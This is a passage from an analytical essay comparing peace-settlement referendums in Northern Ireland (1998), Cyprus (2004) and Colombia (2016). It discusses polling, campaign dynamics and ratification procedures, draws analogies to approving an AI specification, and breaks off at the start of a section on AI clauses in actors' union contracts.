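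The talks could survive a walkout because of a rule called "sufficient consensus", which Conciliation Resources (1999) reprints. The parties aimed for unanimity. If they failed to reach it, the chairman could propose treating a decision as approved, provided that the parties supporting it

- had together won a majority of the votes in the 1996 election,
- represented a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists, and
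- made up a majority of the parties taking part.

The two governments also had to agree, except on Northern Ireland's internal government. And nothing became final until the parties had agreed on everything.

The number of delegates roughly shows who could block a deal, although the rule counted votes. The UUP had 30 of the 61 unionist delegates, just under half, so it could meet the unionist requirement without the DUP if at least one small loyalist party supported it. The SDLP had 21 of the 38 nationalist delegates and could meet the nationalist requirement without Sinn Féin.

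The rule made a deal harder to approve in the talks than in the referendum, where a simple majority of all voters in Northern Ireland was enough. Any text that reached the voters would already have the backing of parties representing most of each community. The convention that drafted the European Union's constitutional treaty instead made a text easier to approve in the convention than at ratification.

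### Testing a package before the vote

During the talks, the researcher Colin Irwin used opinion polls to find out what the public might accept. The Irish Times' *It's the Agreement, stupid* counts eight surveys between April 1996 and May 2000. Each put an average of more than 100 questions or options to about 1,000 people. The questions in *The People's Peace Process* (Irwin, 1999) follow the talks, moving from how to build confidence to the contents of a full settlement and the disposal of weapons.

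In March 1997, 94 per cent of people in Northern Ireland, and 93 per cent of Protestants, supported the principle of a negotiated settlement. This was little help to the negotiators, because people who favour a settlement in principle can still dislike every one on offer. In March 1998, the month before the agreement, a poll tested the outline of an actual package.

Negotiators need to ask about both the individual clauses and the whole package. Asking about each clause shows which ones lose votes, but only asking about the whole package would show that a text made up of popular clauses would still be rejected.

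Irwin, who ran the polls, thinks they helped the negotiations, but nobody knows whether the parties would have reached a deal without them. The polls did give negotiators a source of information that did not depend on what rival politicians claimed their supporters would accept.

### The agreement and the referendum

The last weeks of the talks were secretive and disorderly. According to Conciliation Resources, the British prime minister's office faxed a draft on Northern Ireland's internal government only to the leaders of the UUP and the SDLP. George Mitchell, the former American senator who chaired the talks, learned about it from the SDLP. The two governments also gave him their own text on cross-border institutions and told him to present it, unchanged, as his. Mitchell thought that the UUP's leader, David Trimble, could not accept it, and the parties had to renegotiate it.

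The negotiators reached agreement on 10 April 1998, a day after Mitchell's deadline. The Good Friday Agreement set up a power-sharing government and cross-border bodies and provided for the early release of paramilitary prisoners. Only a small majority of the UUP's delegates supported it, and some left the building before the announcement. Two of them told Amaral that the British prime minister, Tony Blair, had pressed Trimble into accepting a deal that was bad for unionists.

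The referendum took place six weeks later, on 22 May. ARK's *The 1998 Referendums* gives the result in Northern Ireland as 676,966 votes for Yes and 274,879 for No, or 71.1 per cent in favour, on a turnout of 81.1 per cent. The Republic of Ireland voted the same day on a different question, whether to amend its constitution, which claimed Northern Ireland as part of the national territory. Yes won 94.4 per cent of the vote there, on a turnout of about 56 per cent.

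Officials counted Northern Ireland's votes as a single total, so nobody knows exactly how each community voted. *The Erosion of Consent* (Hayes, McAllister and Dowds, 2005) uses a survey, the Northern Ireland Referendum and Election Study, to put the Yes vote at 99 per cent among Catholics and 57 per cent among Protestants. *Results of the Referenda in Northern Ireland and Republic of Ireland* (Melaugh and McKenna) estimates it at 96 or 97 per cent among Catholics and 51 to 53 per cent among Protestants.

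We can check the survey against the official total. If 99 per cent of Catholics and 57 per cent of Protestants voted Yes, about a third of voters must have been Catholic to give 71.1 per cent overall. If 40 per cent were Catholic, the same total would mean that about 52 per cent of Protestants voted Yes. If more than 43 per cent were Catholic, most Protestants would have voted No. This calculation ignores people from neither background, but it shows how much the finding of a Protestant majority for Yes depends on the Catholic share of voters, which nobody recorded.

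Comparing the result with other elections doesn't settle the question either. From the Heart of Europe's *The 1998 referendum* reports that about 130,000 more people voted in the referendum than in the Assembly election a month later. The election results don't show whether these extra voters were unionists or how they voted in May.

Protestants were also less certain about their votes. Hayes and colleagues report that 44 per cent of Protestants decided in the last week, compared with 16 per cent of Catholics. Protestants had reacted well to the agreement at first, but their support fell to between 50 and 60 per cent as more unionist leaders raised objections.

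### The plan for Cyprus

Cyprus had been divided since 1974, when Greece's military government backed a coup on the island and Turkey invaded. Greek Cypriots governed the internationally recognised republic in the south, and Turkish Cypriots ran the north, which only Turkey recognised. By 2004, the UN had been trying for four decades to bring them together.

Each community's leader negotiated for it, with a small delegation. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, supplied successive drafts of a plan for a federation. In March 2003, the Turkish Cypriot leader, Rauf Denktash, refused to put the plan to a referendum. Talks resumed in February 2004 under a new procedure. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on his mission of good offices in Cyprus* (2004) describes it. The two leaders would negotiate until 22 March, and then for another week with the help of Greece and Turkey.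 If they were still deadlocked, Annan would complete the text himself. Both sides committed in advance to holding referendums on the result.

The leaders made little progress. In the final round, at Bürgenstock in Switzerland, they never met formally. The Greek Cypriot side handed over 44 pages of demands without saying which mattered most, and its leader, President Tassos Papadopoulos, was unavailable for three of the six days. Annan completed the plan just before midnight on 31 March.

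The plan proposed a federation of two states with a shared presidential council. It would have returned territory to the Greek Cypriots, let many people displaced in 1974 reclaim some of their property, and reduced the foreign garrisons in stages to 950 Greek and 650 Turkish troops. It came with 131 laws totaling almost 9,000 pages.

The parties in Cyprus had agreed to a procedure for producing a text but not to the text itself, so the plan was not strictly a settlement. An AI specification could reach voters in the same way. Stakeholders who report their preferences to an aggregation procedure may accept the procedure without endorsing the specification it produces. They would then be free to campaign against the specification, as Papadopoulos did against the plan.

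On 7 April, he asked Greek Cypriots on television for a "resounding No". AKEL, the largest party and a traditional supporter of reunification, asked for a postponement and then recommended a "soft No". The Yes campaign got going only in the last ten days. State television refused airtime to Annan's envoy, Álvaro de Soto.

The plan needed a majority in each community. On 24 April, 75.8 per cent of Greek Cypriot voters chose No and 64.9 per cent of Turkish Cypriot voters chose Yes. Deloy and Levy (2004), in *Failure of the referendum on the reunification of the Island*, put turnout at 89 per cent in the south, where voting was compulsory, and 87 per cent in the north. The plan would also have failed if it had needed only a majority of all voters. Even if the two electorates had been the same size, fewer than 45 per cent of all voters would have chosen Yes, and the Greek Cypriot electorate was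 larger.

### Amaral's argument about closed talks

Amaral interviewed politicians, journalists and campaigners in both places in 2014. She concludes that secretive talks among a few leaders prepare a society poorly for a referendum. Voters see the terms late and have heard little debate about them. Parties that had no part in the talks have no stake in defending the result, and civic groups have little time to organise a campaign.

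Amaral's evidence is strongest for the Greek Cypriots. In 2002, De Soto had defended secrecy, speaking of a "fog of Good Offices" in which the truth should come out only at the end. Journalists told her that UN officials rarely spoke to them, so they relied on politicians. Marios Epaminondas, who campaigned for Yes, said this allowed politicians to keep people ignorant and blame the other side for whatever went wrong. When he tried to hand out booklets explaining the plan, people had already decided it was bad. Several people also told her that Greek Cypriot leaders had never explained to the public that they were negotiating a federation.

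Papadopoulos claimed that Annan had given Turkey what it wanted when he filled the gaps in the text. Annan published a detailed account of his changes only in May, a month after the vote. Until then, voters had little chance to check the claim.

In Northern Ireland, by contrast, Mitchell found that leaks became so common that people joked about them. Delegates told Amaral that the talks had been confidential but not secret. Mark Devenport, who covered the talks for the BBC, said the large number of participants made information easier to get. Sinn Féin held local meetings with its supporters, and its delegate Alex Maskey said they "should not have any surprises" from the negotiations. The Women's Coalition asked civic organisations for expert advice, partly to win their support for the talks.

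Turkish Cypriots voted Yes after the same closed talks and the same UN-written ending, which is an obvious difficulty for this argument. Amaral answers that in practice their side was more open. In 2002, 86 Turkish Cypriot organisations wrote to Annan in support of the negotiations. De Soto met business and union leaders, and he consulted opposition politicians while Denktash was refusing to negotiate. Campaigners organised rallies and distributed a pamphlet that explained the plan in a hundred questions and answers. By the time of the referendum, many Turkish Cypriots had been arguing about the plan for two years.

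Secrecy may be the wrong name for what Amaral found, because Greek Cypriots seem to have lacked documents less than they lacked competing explanations from people they trusted. The UN had put the plan on its website in Greek and Turkish in early 2003, more than a year before the vote. The 2004 talks leaked constantly, with Greek Cypriot accounts appearing in the press and Denktash briefing reporters every day. Northern Ireland's negotiators, by contrast, kept the most difficult terms until the end and announced them as a package. Eight parties to a negotiation will usually offer several explanations, while two leaders may offer only one on each side.

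### Other explanations for the votes

The two Cypriot communities also faced different fallbacks. The Republic of Cyprus was due to join the European Union on 1 May, a week after the referendum, whatever the result. The EU had at first seemed likely to require a settlement before entry, but had dropped that idea by the time the republic signed its accession treaty in April 2003. Deloy and Levy write that Greek Cypriots had nothing to lose by voting No, while Turkish Cypriots had everything to gain from reunification after decades of isolation. Greek Cypriots, who had the better fallback, were harder to satisfy, as the agenda-setter model predicts.

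Annan's report says much the same about the leaders. Denktash would not compromise when a settlement could still have affected both sides' path into the EU. By the time a new Turkish Cypriot leadership was willing to compromise, the Greek Cypriots had much less reason to.

Some Greek Cypriots also expected a second offer, according to the UN. Papadopoulos encouraged this expectation by saying that they were rejecting "this specific peace plan" and not a solution as such. But the Turkish Cypriots had approved the plan and did not want to reopen it, and Annan saw no basis for new talks. The island was still divided twelve years later, when Amaral finished her thesis.

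In Northern Ireland, a No vote would have meant continued rule from London and a risk to ceasefires that the IRA had already broken once. Unionists also had reason to worry that a second offer would be worse than the first. Hayes and colleagues quote the political scientist Donald Horowitz's observation that "every time unionism walked away from the table, it was offered less".

Voters may also have followed their leaders. The Greek Cypriot president and largest party recommended No, and the community voted No. Amaral thinks the UN's role made it easier for Papadopoulos to recommend No, since he could disown a text he had not signed. But many of the Greek Cypriot politicians she interviewed believed he had never wanted a federation, in which case a more open process would not have changed his advice. Denktash also campaigned for No and lost, though his own prime minister, Mehmet Ali Talat,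 and the Turkish government opposed him. Leaders sometimes followed voters, too. DISY, the second-largest Greek Cypriot party, had seen polls putting No above 60 per cent when it decided to support Yes, but its divided leadership never ran a full campaign.

A simpler possibility is that Greek Cypriots disliked the terms. The Government of Cyprus' *The Cyprus Question* calls the plan one-sided and says it would not have reunited the country. In surveys, No voters objected to the continuing Turkish military presence, the rules on property and citizenship for settlers from Turkey. Amaral replies that these surveys were done after the referendum, so people may have picked up the objections from the campaign. This is a fair criticism of the surveys, but it doesn't show that the objections were insincere or mistaken. Annan, who had reason to defend his plan, admitted that many Greek Cypriots had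 built prosperous lives in the south and saw little gain in a settlement and "quite a lot of inconvenience and risk".

The Northern Irish vote suggests that people will accept terms they consider unfair if the fallback is bad enough. In 1998, 56 per cent of Protestants thought the agreement benefited nationalists more, and 1 per cent thought unionists benefited more. Since 57 per cent said they had voted for it, a fair number must have approved a deal they thought favoured the other side.

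### What the comparison can establish

The table sets out the four communities side by side. The Yes figures for Northern Ireland cover the range of the two estimates.

| Community | Represented in the final talks | Leaders' advice | If the deal failed | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Irish nationalists | Both main parties | Yes from both | Rule from London, ceasefires at risk | 96–99% |
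| Turkish Cypriots | Leaders of several parties | Yes from the prime minister and Turkey, No from the president | Continued isolation | 64.9% |
| Northern Irish unionists | The UUP and two small loyalist parties | Yes from a divided UUP, No from the DUP | Rule from London, perhaps a worse offer later | 51–57% |
| Greek Cypriots | The president's delegation | No from the president and the largest party | EU membership a week later | 24.2% |

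Support was highest among Northern Irish nationalists, whose two main parties were both in the final talks, and lowest among Greek Cypriots, who were represented only by the president's delegation. Unionists, whose side of the talks did not include the DUP, fell in between. This broadly fits Amaral's argument, but explanations based on leaders' advice or on the fallback if the settlement was rejected would predict nearly the same order. With only four communities and at least three explanations that predict similar results, the votes aren't enough to determine how much each one mattered.

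The explanations may also depend on one another. Amaral accepts that the prospect of joining the EU motivated Turkish Cypriots, and says it set off the wave of organising that brought them closer to the talks. If so, a bad fallback led to both the involvement and the Yes vote, and some of the apparent effect of involvement was due to the fallback. Something similar may have happened among unionists. The DUP left the talks because it opposed sharing power with Sinn Féin, and it would probably have campaigned against the agreement even if it had stayed.

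Another problem is that the two procedures let different kinds of text reach voters. Under Northern Ireland's sufficient consensus rule, a text without broad party support would have failed in the talks. The Cypriot procedure was meant to get a text past uncooperative leaders. Amaral notes that it removed Denktash's veto, but it also removed Papadopoulos's. If Cyprus had used Northern Ireland's rule, there would probably have been no referendum in 2004. Inclusive talks can therefore have a better record in referendums without changing any voter's mind, because fewer unpopular deals reach a vote.

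The interviews help explain how closed talks might affect a campaign, which can't be learned from the vote totals. Journalists and campaigners described specific obstacles, such as having no independent source to check a politician's account, and the UN's report supports several of these descriptions. The closed process therefore probably lost the plan some votes, but the interviews don't make it likely that a better process would have won the additional 26 per cent of Greek Cypriot voters the plan needed. Amaral's interviewees were also recalling events from at least ten years earlier, and many had campaigned for one side. Petrikkos, reviewing her later book *Making Peace with Referendums*, asks for more statistical evidence and more attention to the motives of the politicians and media who turned people towards No.

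The better-supported lesson for designing a ratification vote is that it matters who has endorsed the text before the campaign begins. If a group's main representatives have not, they can lead the opposition, and the drafters may have no local ally to defend the text.

### What the 1998 majority secured

The referendum gave the Good Friday Agreement enough authority for implementation to begin. Northern Ireland elected an Assembly in June 1998, and unionists and nationalists later formed a joint government. But majority approval of the text left the meaning of some parts unsettled.

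The parties had left the terms of IRA disarmament vague. Hayes and colleagues explain that unionists expected Sinn Féin's participation to mean the IRA would disarm, while republicans thought they had agreed to disarm in stages, at a pace that depended on political progress. This ambiguity helped both sides win their supporters' backing for the agreement, but later caused repeated crises. The British government suspended the new institutions for four months in 2000. Trimble resigned as first minister in 2001 over the lack of disarmament, returned after the IRA put some weapons out of use, and left office again in 2002.

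A formal AI specification would leave less room for this kind of vagueness, because engineers cannot check a system against a term with two meanings. That should prevent some later disputes, but negotiators would also lose a tool that helped the Good Friday Agreement pass.

Later surveys asked people how they would vote if the referendum were held again. The share of Protestants choosing Yes fell to 53 per cent in 1999, 47 per cent in 2000 and 46 per cent in 2003, when 96 per cent of Catholics chose Yes. About two thirds of all voters would still have approved the agreement, so it would have passed again under the rule used in 1998, but it would have failed under a rule that required a majority in each community. Among Protestants who had changed their minds since 1998, a major complaint was that the institutions did not work.

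## Colombia in 2016: a rejected deal, a revision and a vote in Congress

Colombia's president, Juan Manuel Santos, had followed Northern Ireland's peace process with interest. In 2011, as Collin recounts in Good Authority (2016), he asked Tony Blair's former chief of staff for advice on making peace with the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), left-wing guerrillas who had been fighting the state since 1964. In October 2016, Colombians voted on the agreement his government had reached with the FARC and rejected it by less than half a percentage point. The two sides then revised the text, and Congress approved it without a second popular vote.

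### From the talks to the plebiscite

Formal talks began in October 2012, first in Oslo and then in Havana. They covered rural development, the FARC's entry into politics, the end of the fighting, illegal drugs, the victims of the war, and how to implement and ratify the agreement. Matanock and García-Sánchez (2017), in *The Colombian Paradox*, write that the talks completed a break between Santos and his predecessor, Álvaro Uribe. Santos had been Uribe's defence minister and had won the presidency in 2010 with his backing, but Uribe now accused him of conceding too much and founded a party, Centro Democrático, to oppose him.

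Santos did not have to hold a plebiscite. He proposed a popular vote in January 2013, partly to give a future agreement legitimacy that Uribe could not easily dispute. The FARC preferred a constituent assembly, an elected body that would rewrite the constitution, and paused the talks that August to study his bill. Both sides eventually agreed to accept whatever form of popular participation the Constitutional Court approved. *Congreso de la República puede refrendar nuevo acuerdo de paz* (Consejo de Estado, 2016) reproduces the clause. The Court allowed the plebiscite but limited its legal force. As the Colombian publication Sur explains, voters would be judging a political decision by the president, and their answer would not change any law by itself.

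The decree calling the vote asked Colombians whether they supported the final agreement to end the conflict and build "a stable and lasting peace" (Corte Constitucional, *Sentencia C-030 de 2018*, 2018). To pass, Yes needed more votes than No, and votes from more than 13 per cent of the electoral roll.

On 2 October 2016, 6,377,482 people voted Yes and 6,431,376 voted No, according to The Guardian (2016). Only about 37 per cent of the electorate took part, which implies a roll of roughly 35 million and a threshold of about 4.5 million Yes votes. Yes easily passed that threshold but lost by 53,894 votes.

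### Popular and unpopular clauses

The agreement, almost 300 pages long, promised land reform and help for farmers who stopped growing coca. The FARC would disarm and become a legal party, with ten guaranteed seats in Congress until 2026. A special tribunal would judge serious crimes committed by both sides. According to *Pitfall to Peace* (Carlin, Love and colleagues, 2020), people who had committed grave abuses would face five to eight years of restricted movement if they told the truth and made reparations, or twenty years in prison if they did not.

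Most people liked some of these clauses and disliked others. *Elite Political Cues and Attitude Formation in Post-Conflict Contexts* (Garbiras-Díaz, García-Sánchez and Matanock, 2020) draws on interviews with 1,391 people in the areas worst affected by the war, conducted in late 2017, a year after the plebiscite.

| Provision | Support |
|---|---|
| Programmes to replace coca with other crops | 83% |
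| Distributing unused land to peasants | 82% |
| Special seats in Congress for conflict areas | 68% |
| The agreement as a whole | 53% |
| Letting the FARC create a political party | 36% |
| Reduced penalties for former FARC members | 36% |
| Restricted liberty without jail for former FARC members | 28% |
| Amnesty for former FARC members | 25% |

The government could not simply drop the unpopular clauses, because the FARC had agreed to disarm in return for them.

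In July 2016, Carlin and colleagues tested how individual provisions affected support for the agreement by showing 2,807 Colombians pairs of hypothetical agreements. Each contained five provisions drawn at random from ten that the negotiators had accepted, and people chose the one they would rather vote for. Including a legal party for the FARC made people 13 percentage points less likely to choose an agreement, the largest negative effect of any provision. The twenty-year sentence for those who refused to confess had the largest positive effect.

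They had found a similar reaction in June 2014, when 3,400 people read about Felipe, an ordinary FARC member whose actions had led to a kidnapping. Felipe had confessed and given up his weapons, and he would not go to jail. Readers who were told that he could now stand for election rated the outcome 0.67 points lower, on a seven-point scale of fairness and contribution to peace, than readers who were told that he could not. When 1,000 of the same people took part again seven months later, the difference was 0.62 points.

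Tellez (2019), in *Peace agreement design and public support for peace*, also asked Colombians to judge agreements with randomly varied terms. They cared most about how an agreement punished enemy combatants. Carlin and colleagues gave more emphasis to the FARC's political rights. Either way, people objected mainly to what the FARC would receive, not to peace talks themselves.

People may dislike a proposal simply because the other side supports it. *Considering concessions* (Matanock and Garbiras-Díaz, 2018) tested this with a proposal to give conflict regions more seats in Congress. Among people living in those regions, support was 44.4 per cent when they heard only the proposal, but 31 per cent when they also heard that the FARC had endorsed it. This is a problem for any negotiated settlement, because the other side has to endorse it too.

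### Party loyalty and the experience of war

*Opposition Support and the Experience of Violence Explain Colombian Peace Referendum Results* (Dávalos, Morales and colleagues, 2018) compared the vote in 860 municipalities. Yes received about 0.6 percentage points less for every additional point Centro Democrático had won in the 2014 presidential election. Municipalities with more victims of the war per head were more likely to vote Yes, even after allowing for party support and the local economy. The difference was fairly small, about 2.3 points for a tenfold increase in victims.

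It also mattered who had committed the violence. Kreiman and Masullo (2020), in *Who Shot the Bullets?*, found no effect on the vote when they counted attacks by all armed groups together. When they separated the groups, a doubling of past FARC attacks was associated with a Yes vote about 0.7 points higher, while a doubling of attacks by right-wing paramilitaries and their successors was associated with one about 0.9 points lower. They attribute this to people's desire for safety. The agreement would stop the FARC's attacks, but other armed groups were not part of it and might punish anyone who seemed to support their enemy.

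Interviews in some of these places support this explanation. In Bojayá, where the FARC had committed one of its worst atrocities, 95.7 per cent voted Yes, and a resident described the vote as a chance to end 52 years of conflict. In Ocaña, which had suffered badly from paramilitaries, only 30 per cent voted Yes. A community leader there said the paramilitaries' successors had used threats and extortion to influence the vote. Kreiman and Masullo acknowledge they have not tested these motives systematically.

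A municipality's results can't show how individual victims there voted. *War Dynamics and the “NO” Vote in the Colombian Referendum*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, reports that polling stations within the same municipality often produced different results. Surveys of individuals avoid this problem. *Determinants of Colombian attitudes toward the peace process* (2018), which uses a 2014 survey, attributes people's views of the talks more to their politics than to their experience of the conflict.

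### Votes on the text and votes on Santos

At the time of the plebiscite, 29 per cent of Colombians approved of Santos and 52 per cent approved of Uribe. Some people may therefore have voted No to punish an unpopular president. Matanock and García-Sánchez report that, across municipalities, the No vote correlated strongly (0.77) with the 2014 vote for Óscar Iván Zuluaga, Uribe's candidate. *Voting for Peace* (Álvarez-Vanegas, Garzón-Vergara and Bernal, 2016) calls the plebiscite "a poor copy" of the second round of the 2014 election.

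This correlation does not show that voters ignored the text. The talks were a central issue in the 2014 election, so many people probably voted for Zuluaga because they already opposed a deal with the FARC. They would have voted No in 2016 whatever they thought of Santos's record on jobs or corruption.

The vote totals help a little more:

| | 2014 runoff | 2016 plebiscite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
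| Santos, then Yes | 7,816,986 | 6,377,482 | −1,439,504 |
| Zuluaga, then No | 6,905,001 | 6,431,376 | −473,625 |

Both camps lost votes, but Yes lost three times as many. The totals don't show how many of Santos's former voters stayed at home and how many switched, but a survey that Carlin and colleagues use suggests that staying at home explains much of the loss. Of 1,356 people interviewed in the weeks before the plebiscite, 38 per cent intended to vote Yes, 20 per cent intended to vote No and 38 per cent did not intend to vote. About 63 per cent didn't vote. Unless many people hid their intention to vote No, most of those who planned to vote but didn't were supporters of the agreement.

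Tropical Storm Matthew caused floods on the Caribbean coast, where support for the agreement was high, and Dávalos and colleagues think the lower turnout there may have decided the result. The margin was only 54,000 votes, so almost every other explanation could also be right.

Experiments can more clearly separate reactions to the agreement's terms from reactions to the politicians. The hypothetical agreements and the story about Felipe did not mention Santos, so the hostility they revealed was to the terms. In their 2017 survey, Garbiras-Díaz and colleagues instead kept the terms fixed and varied whether respondents heard that a politician had endorsed them. They described two proposals that were then part of putting the agreement into effect. These were the special tribunal, which Santos supported, and Uribe's plan to let existing parties compete for the special seats in conflict areas.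 Respondents rated each proposal from 1 to 7.

Uribe's endorsement raised support for his plan by 0.91 points among people who liked him and made almost no difference among everyone else. Among people who liked Santos, support for the tribunal was only 0.15 points higher with his endorsement, a difference that could easily be chance. Among those who did not like him, it was 0.27 points lower, though the evidence for that drop is weak. Giving some people more information about the proposals had no clear effect on their support.

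So Santos was a poor advocate for his own agreement, and Uribe could sway his followers' opinions. But the experiment took place after the plebiscite and tested proposals that few people knew well. Views of the main agreement were probably harder to change after four years of public argument. Even so, only 14.4 per cent of people surveyed could identify the maximum prison sentence the special court could impose, although the penalties had been among the most disputed parts of the agreement.

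The No campaign made it harder to separate the agreement from the president. One of its slogans was "No + Santos", meaning "no more Santos". Dávalos and colleagues say it also linked the agreement to the governments of Cuba and Venezuela, and to a supposed plan to impose "gender ideology" on schoolchildren. Its manager, Juan Carlos Vélez, said afterwards that the campaign had wanted people to be angry when they voted. The government answered some of the campaign's attacks badly. It first denied that former fighters would receive a temporary income, then played down the payments, instead of explaining why paying people to leave an armed group might be worthwhile.

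### The revised agreement

Before the vote, Santos and his negotiators had said there was no Plan B. Afterwards, the government and the FARC both promised to keep their ceasefire. Many No voters said they had wanted a renegotiation, not a return to war, and had expected a second offer, as many Greeks had in 2015.

The government held meetings with the agreement's opponents, and Santos and Uribe finally discussed peace face to face. The negotiators then went back to Havana, and in November they signed a new text. The main changes were these:

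- The FARC had to declare its assets and hand them over to compensate victims.
- Only Colombian judges would sit on the special tribunal, which would have a limited time to bring charges.
- The text defined restricted liberty more precisely, including where people serving these sentences would have to live.
- The agreement as a whole would no longer become part of the constitution.
- New wording protected private property and clarified the passages on gender, which had worried religious groups.

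The No side did not get its two most important demands, prison for FARC leaders guilty of grave crimes and a ban on their holding political office. The FARC had least reason to give way on these points, since its leaders would hardly have signed an agreement that sent them to jail. The FARC's party kept its ten guaranteed seats. Carlin and colleagues also list the removal of sixteen special seats for conflict areas as a key change, but Garbiras-Díaz and colleagues describe Congress still voting on those seats in November 2017, so they must have survived the revision.

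The new text was closer to what No voters had asked for, but nobody knows how many of them it satisfied. A poll after the plebiscite put support for the peace process at 73 per cent, up from 57 per cent in August. But voters had rejected the first agreement despite general support for peace talks.

### Congress in place of the voters

Santos decided against a second plebiscite and took the revised agreement to Congress, two months after voters had split almost evenly on the original. The Senate approved it by 75 votes to 0, and 130 members of the House of Representatives voted for it, according to Sur. Centro Democrático, which held 20 of the 102 Senate seats and 19 of the 166 House seats, boycotted the vote.

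The decision had legal consequences because of a constitutional amendment that Congress had passed in July. The amendment created a faster procedure for laws implementing the agreement, but it would take effect only after "popular ratification". If approval by Congress did not count as popular ratification, the government would have to use the slower, ordinary procedure. The Council of State, which advises the government on legal questions, had already said that Congress could ratify the new agreement.

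On 13 December 2016, after Congress had voted, the Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) explained in *Sentencia C-699 de 2016* what popular ratification meant. Its earlier rulings had not given the term a fixed definition. The Court treated ratification as a process that could have several stages, as long as the people took part directly. If they voted first, an institution such as Congress could finish the process.

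The Constitutional Court attached conditions, which it restated in *Sentencia C-160 de 2017*. Later decisions had to interpret, respect and develop the result of the vote in good faith. The body that completed the process had to have democratic legitimacy and decide freely after deliberation. According to Sur's *La Corte Constitucional le cumplió a la paz del país*, the Court recognised the people's power to order changes to what they had voted on. It left an institution such as Congress to decide first whether the revised agreement met the conditions, subject to later review by the courts.

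The No vote can reasonably be read as an instruction to renegotiate, which the government followed. Voters had rejected one particular text, and the government did not put that text into effect. It consulted the No side, changed many clauses and submitted the revised agreement to the elected Congress. The plebiscite could not change the law by itself, so a No could not forbid every future agreement with the FARC.

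Uribe's party accused the government of betraying the people's will. The strongest argument for that accusation is that the Court let the losing side judge its own compliance. The government had campaigned for Yes, and its allies dominated the Congress that decided whether the changes respected the No vote. If voters had approved the first agreement, nobody would have suggested that Congress could finish the process by rejecting it. People who had voted No also had no way to say whether the revision met their objections, whereas Danish and Irish voters at least got a second vote on the treaties they had rejected.

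Congress is also an imperfect guide to what voters think. Williamson's *What do politicians know about citizens' preferences for peace agreement provisions?* summarises a study in which members of Congress greatly underestimated public support for at least one provision of the agreement. Their approval is therefore a weak substitute for asking people directly. The finding does not suggest that legislators forced unwanted terms on the public, because their mistake made them too cautious about that provision.

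The Court's argument is more convincing as an account of what Colombian law permitted than as evidence that the people had ratified the new agreement, because they never voted on it. The government had a practical reason to avoid another vote, since a second No could have ended the ceasefire, but any government that feared losing would have the same reason.

Opponents later won a narrower victory in court. Iván Duque, a senator from Uribe's party, and others challenged the faster procedure for passing implementing laws. Under it, Congress could amend a bill only with the government's consent and had to vote on each bill as a whole. Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-332/17* (2017) struck down both rules that May. Congress had accepted the agreement as a single package, but it could now change the individual laws needed to carry it out.

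### Whether the plebiscite widened the split

Matanock and García-Sánchez argue that a popular vote is a poor way to overcome divisions between political leaders because it tends to amplify them. Peace agreements are complicated, so voters follow politicians they trust. Leaders who oppose an agreement can easily present its compromises as gifts to the rebels, and a campaign gives them an audience and a clear target.

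Their main evidence is a series of national surveys from 2004 to 2016, most with about 1,500 interviews. Before Santos and Uribe fell out in 2011, well over 60 per cent of Colombians supported a negotiated end to the conflict. Support then fell to between 55 and 58 per cent. The share who thought forgiveness and reconciliation with the FARC were possible fell further, from around 60 per cent in 2006–2008 to 40 per cent in 2014. Both declines started before the negotiators announced their first partial agreement in May 2013, which suggests people were reacting to the politicians rather than to particular terms.

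This is good evidence that a split among leaders can divide the public, but much weaker evidence about the effects of plebiscites. Santos and Uribe split before the plebiscite, and most of the fall in support also came before it. Support for a negotiated solution rose in 2016, the year of the campaign. Ordinary elections in 2014 and 2018 also set the two camps against each other. To show that the plebiscite made the division worse, we would need to know what would have happened if Congress had ratified the first agreement directly, which Uribe would almost certainly have opposed too.

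The vote briefly brought the rivals together, because losing it gave Santos a stronger reason to negotiate with Uribe. But their talks did not produce an agreement, and the way the process ended gave Uribe's party a new grievance.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a popular vote will not overcome an opposition that can mobilise about half the voters and gives that opposition a chance to defeat the settlement. Most of Northern Ireland's parties supported its agreement, so the DUP's opposition was not enough to defeat it. In Colombia, Santos had won re-election with just under 51 per cent of the vote and had since become less popular.

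Matanock and García-Sánchez suggest that leaders should first satisfy the main political factions, and that any popular vote might be limited to the areas most affected by the conflict. People there generally supported the agreement more, and they might study it more carefully because it would change their daily lives. Their later experiment with Garbiras-Díaz casts doubt on the second reason. It took place in those areas, and Uribe's endorsement still had a large effect on his supporters, while extra information had no clear effect. A regional vote would probably have approved the agreement in 2016, but mainly because it would have excluded the places most likely to vote No.

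### Putting the agreement into effect

The FARC disarmed and became a legal party, so the central exchange in the agreement survived the plebiscite. In the 2018 elections, the party won no seats beyond the ten the agreement guaranteed it. Other parts of the agreement depended on Congress passing a long series of laws, and the opposition had more influence there.

In November 2017, a bill to create the sixteen seats for conflict areas failed to get the required majority, although 68 per cent of people in those areas supported the idea. The Constitutional Court revived the seats in 2021, and voters filled them for the first time in 2022. The special tribunal began work in March 2018 but faced repeated political obstacles, many of them from Centro Democrático.

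Duque won the presidency later that year. Some candidates had described the election as a second vote on the agreement, which was easier to argue because the public had never voted on the revised text. Garbiras-Díaz and colleagues report that implementation slowed after the agreement's opponents gained power. By 2019, Congress had rejected many of the measures that needed its approval or left them off its agenda. Former fighters also remained in danger, and more than 24 were killed in the first part of 2020.

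It is hard to say how much of this delay resulted from the No vote. A narrow Yes would have denied opponents the argument that the government had ignored the people, and might have discouraged some members of Congress from blocking the laws. But nearly half of voters would still have opposed the agreement, and Duque might have won anyway. Later governments would have faced the same costs and the same armed groups in areas the FARC had left.

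The dispute over punishment lasted longest. In September 2025, nearly nine years after the plebiscite, the special tribunal issued its first sentences against the FARC's former leaders. It gave seven of them eight years of restricted liberty and reparation work for kidnapping but no prison time, the kind of penalty the No campaign had most opposed. The division between the Yes and No camps has also persisted. *Apologies, forgiveness, and the peace-agreement divide in Colombia*, published in The Loop, describes research in which people's position on the agreement still helped predict how willing they were to forgive former fighters.

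## Votes on negotiated AI rules so far

Votes on negotiated AI rules have so far had lower stakes, and usually smaller electorates, than Colombia's national vote on how to end a war. Hollywood film and television workers have held several, because their unions ask members to approve each contract with the studios. Two groups in California planned a statewide vote on AI chatbots for children, but the legislature passed a negotiated law instead.

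### AI clauses in the actors' contracts

SAG-AFTRA, a union of about 160,000 actors, stunt performers, broadcasters and others, bargains with an alliance of the major studios and streaming companies. An impasse over AI helped cause its 118-day strike in 2023. The contract that followed contained the union's first protections against AI, and the two sides revised them in 2026.

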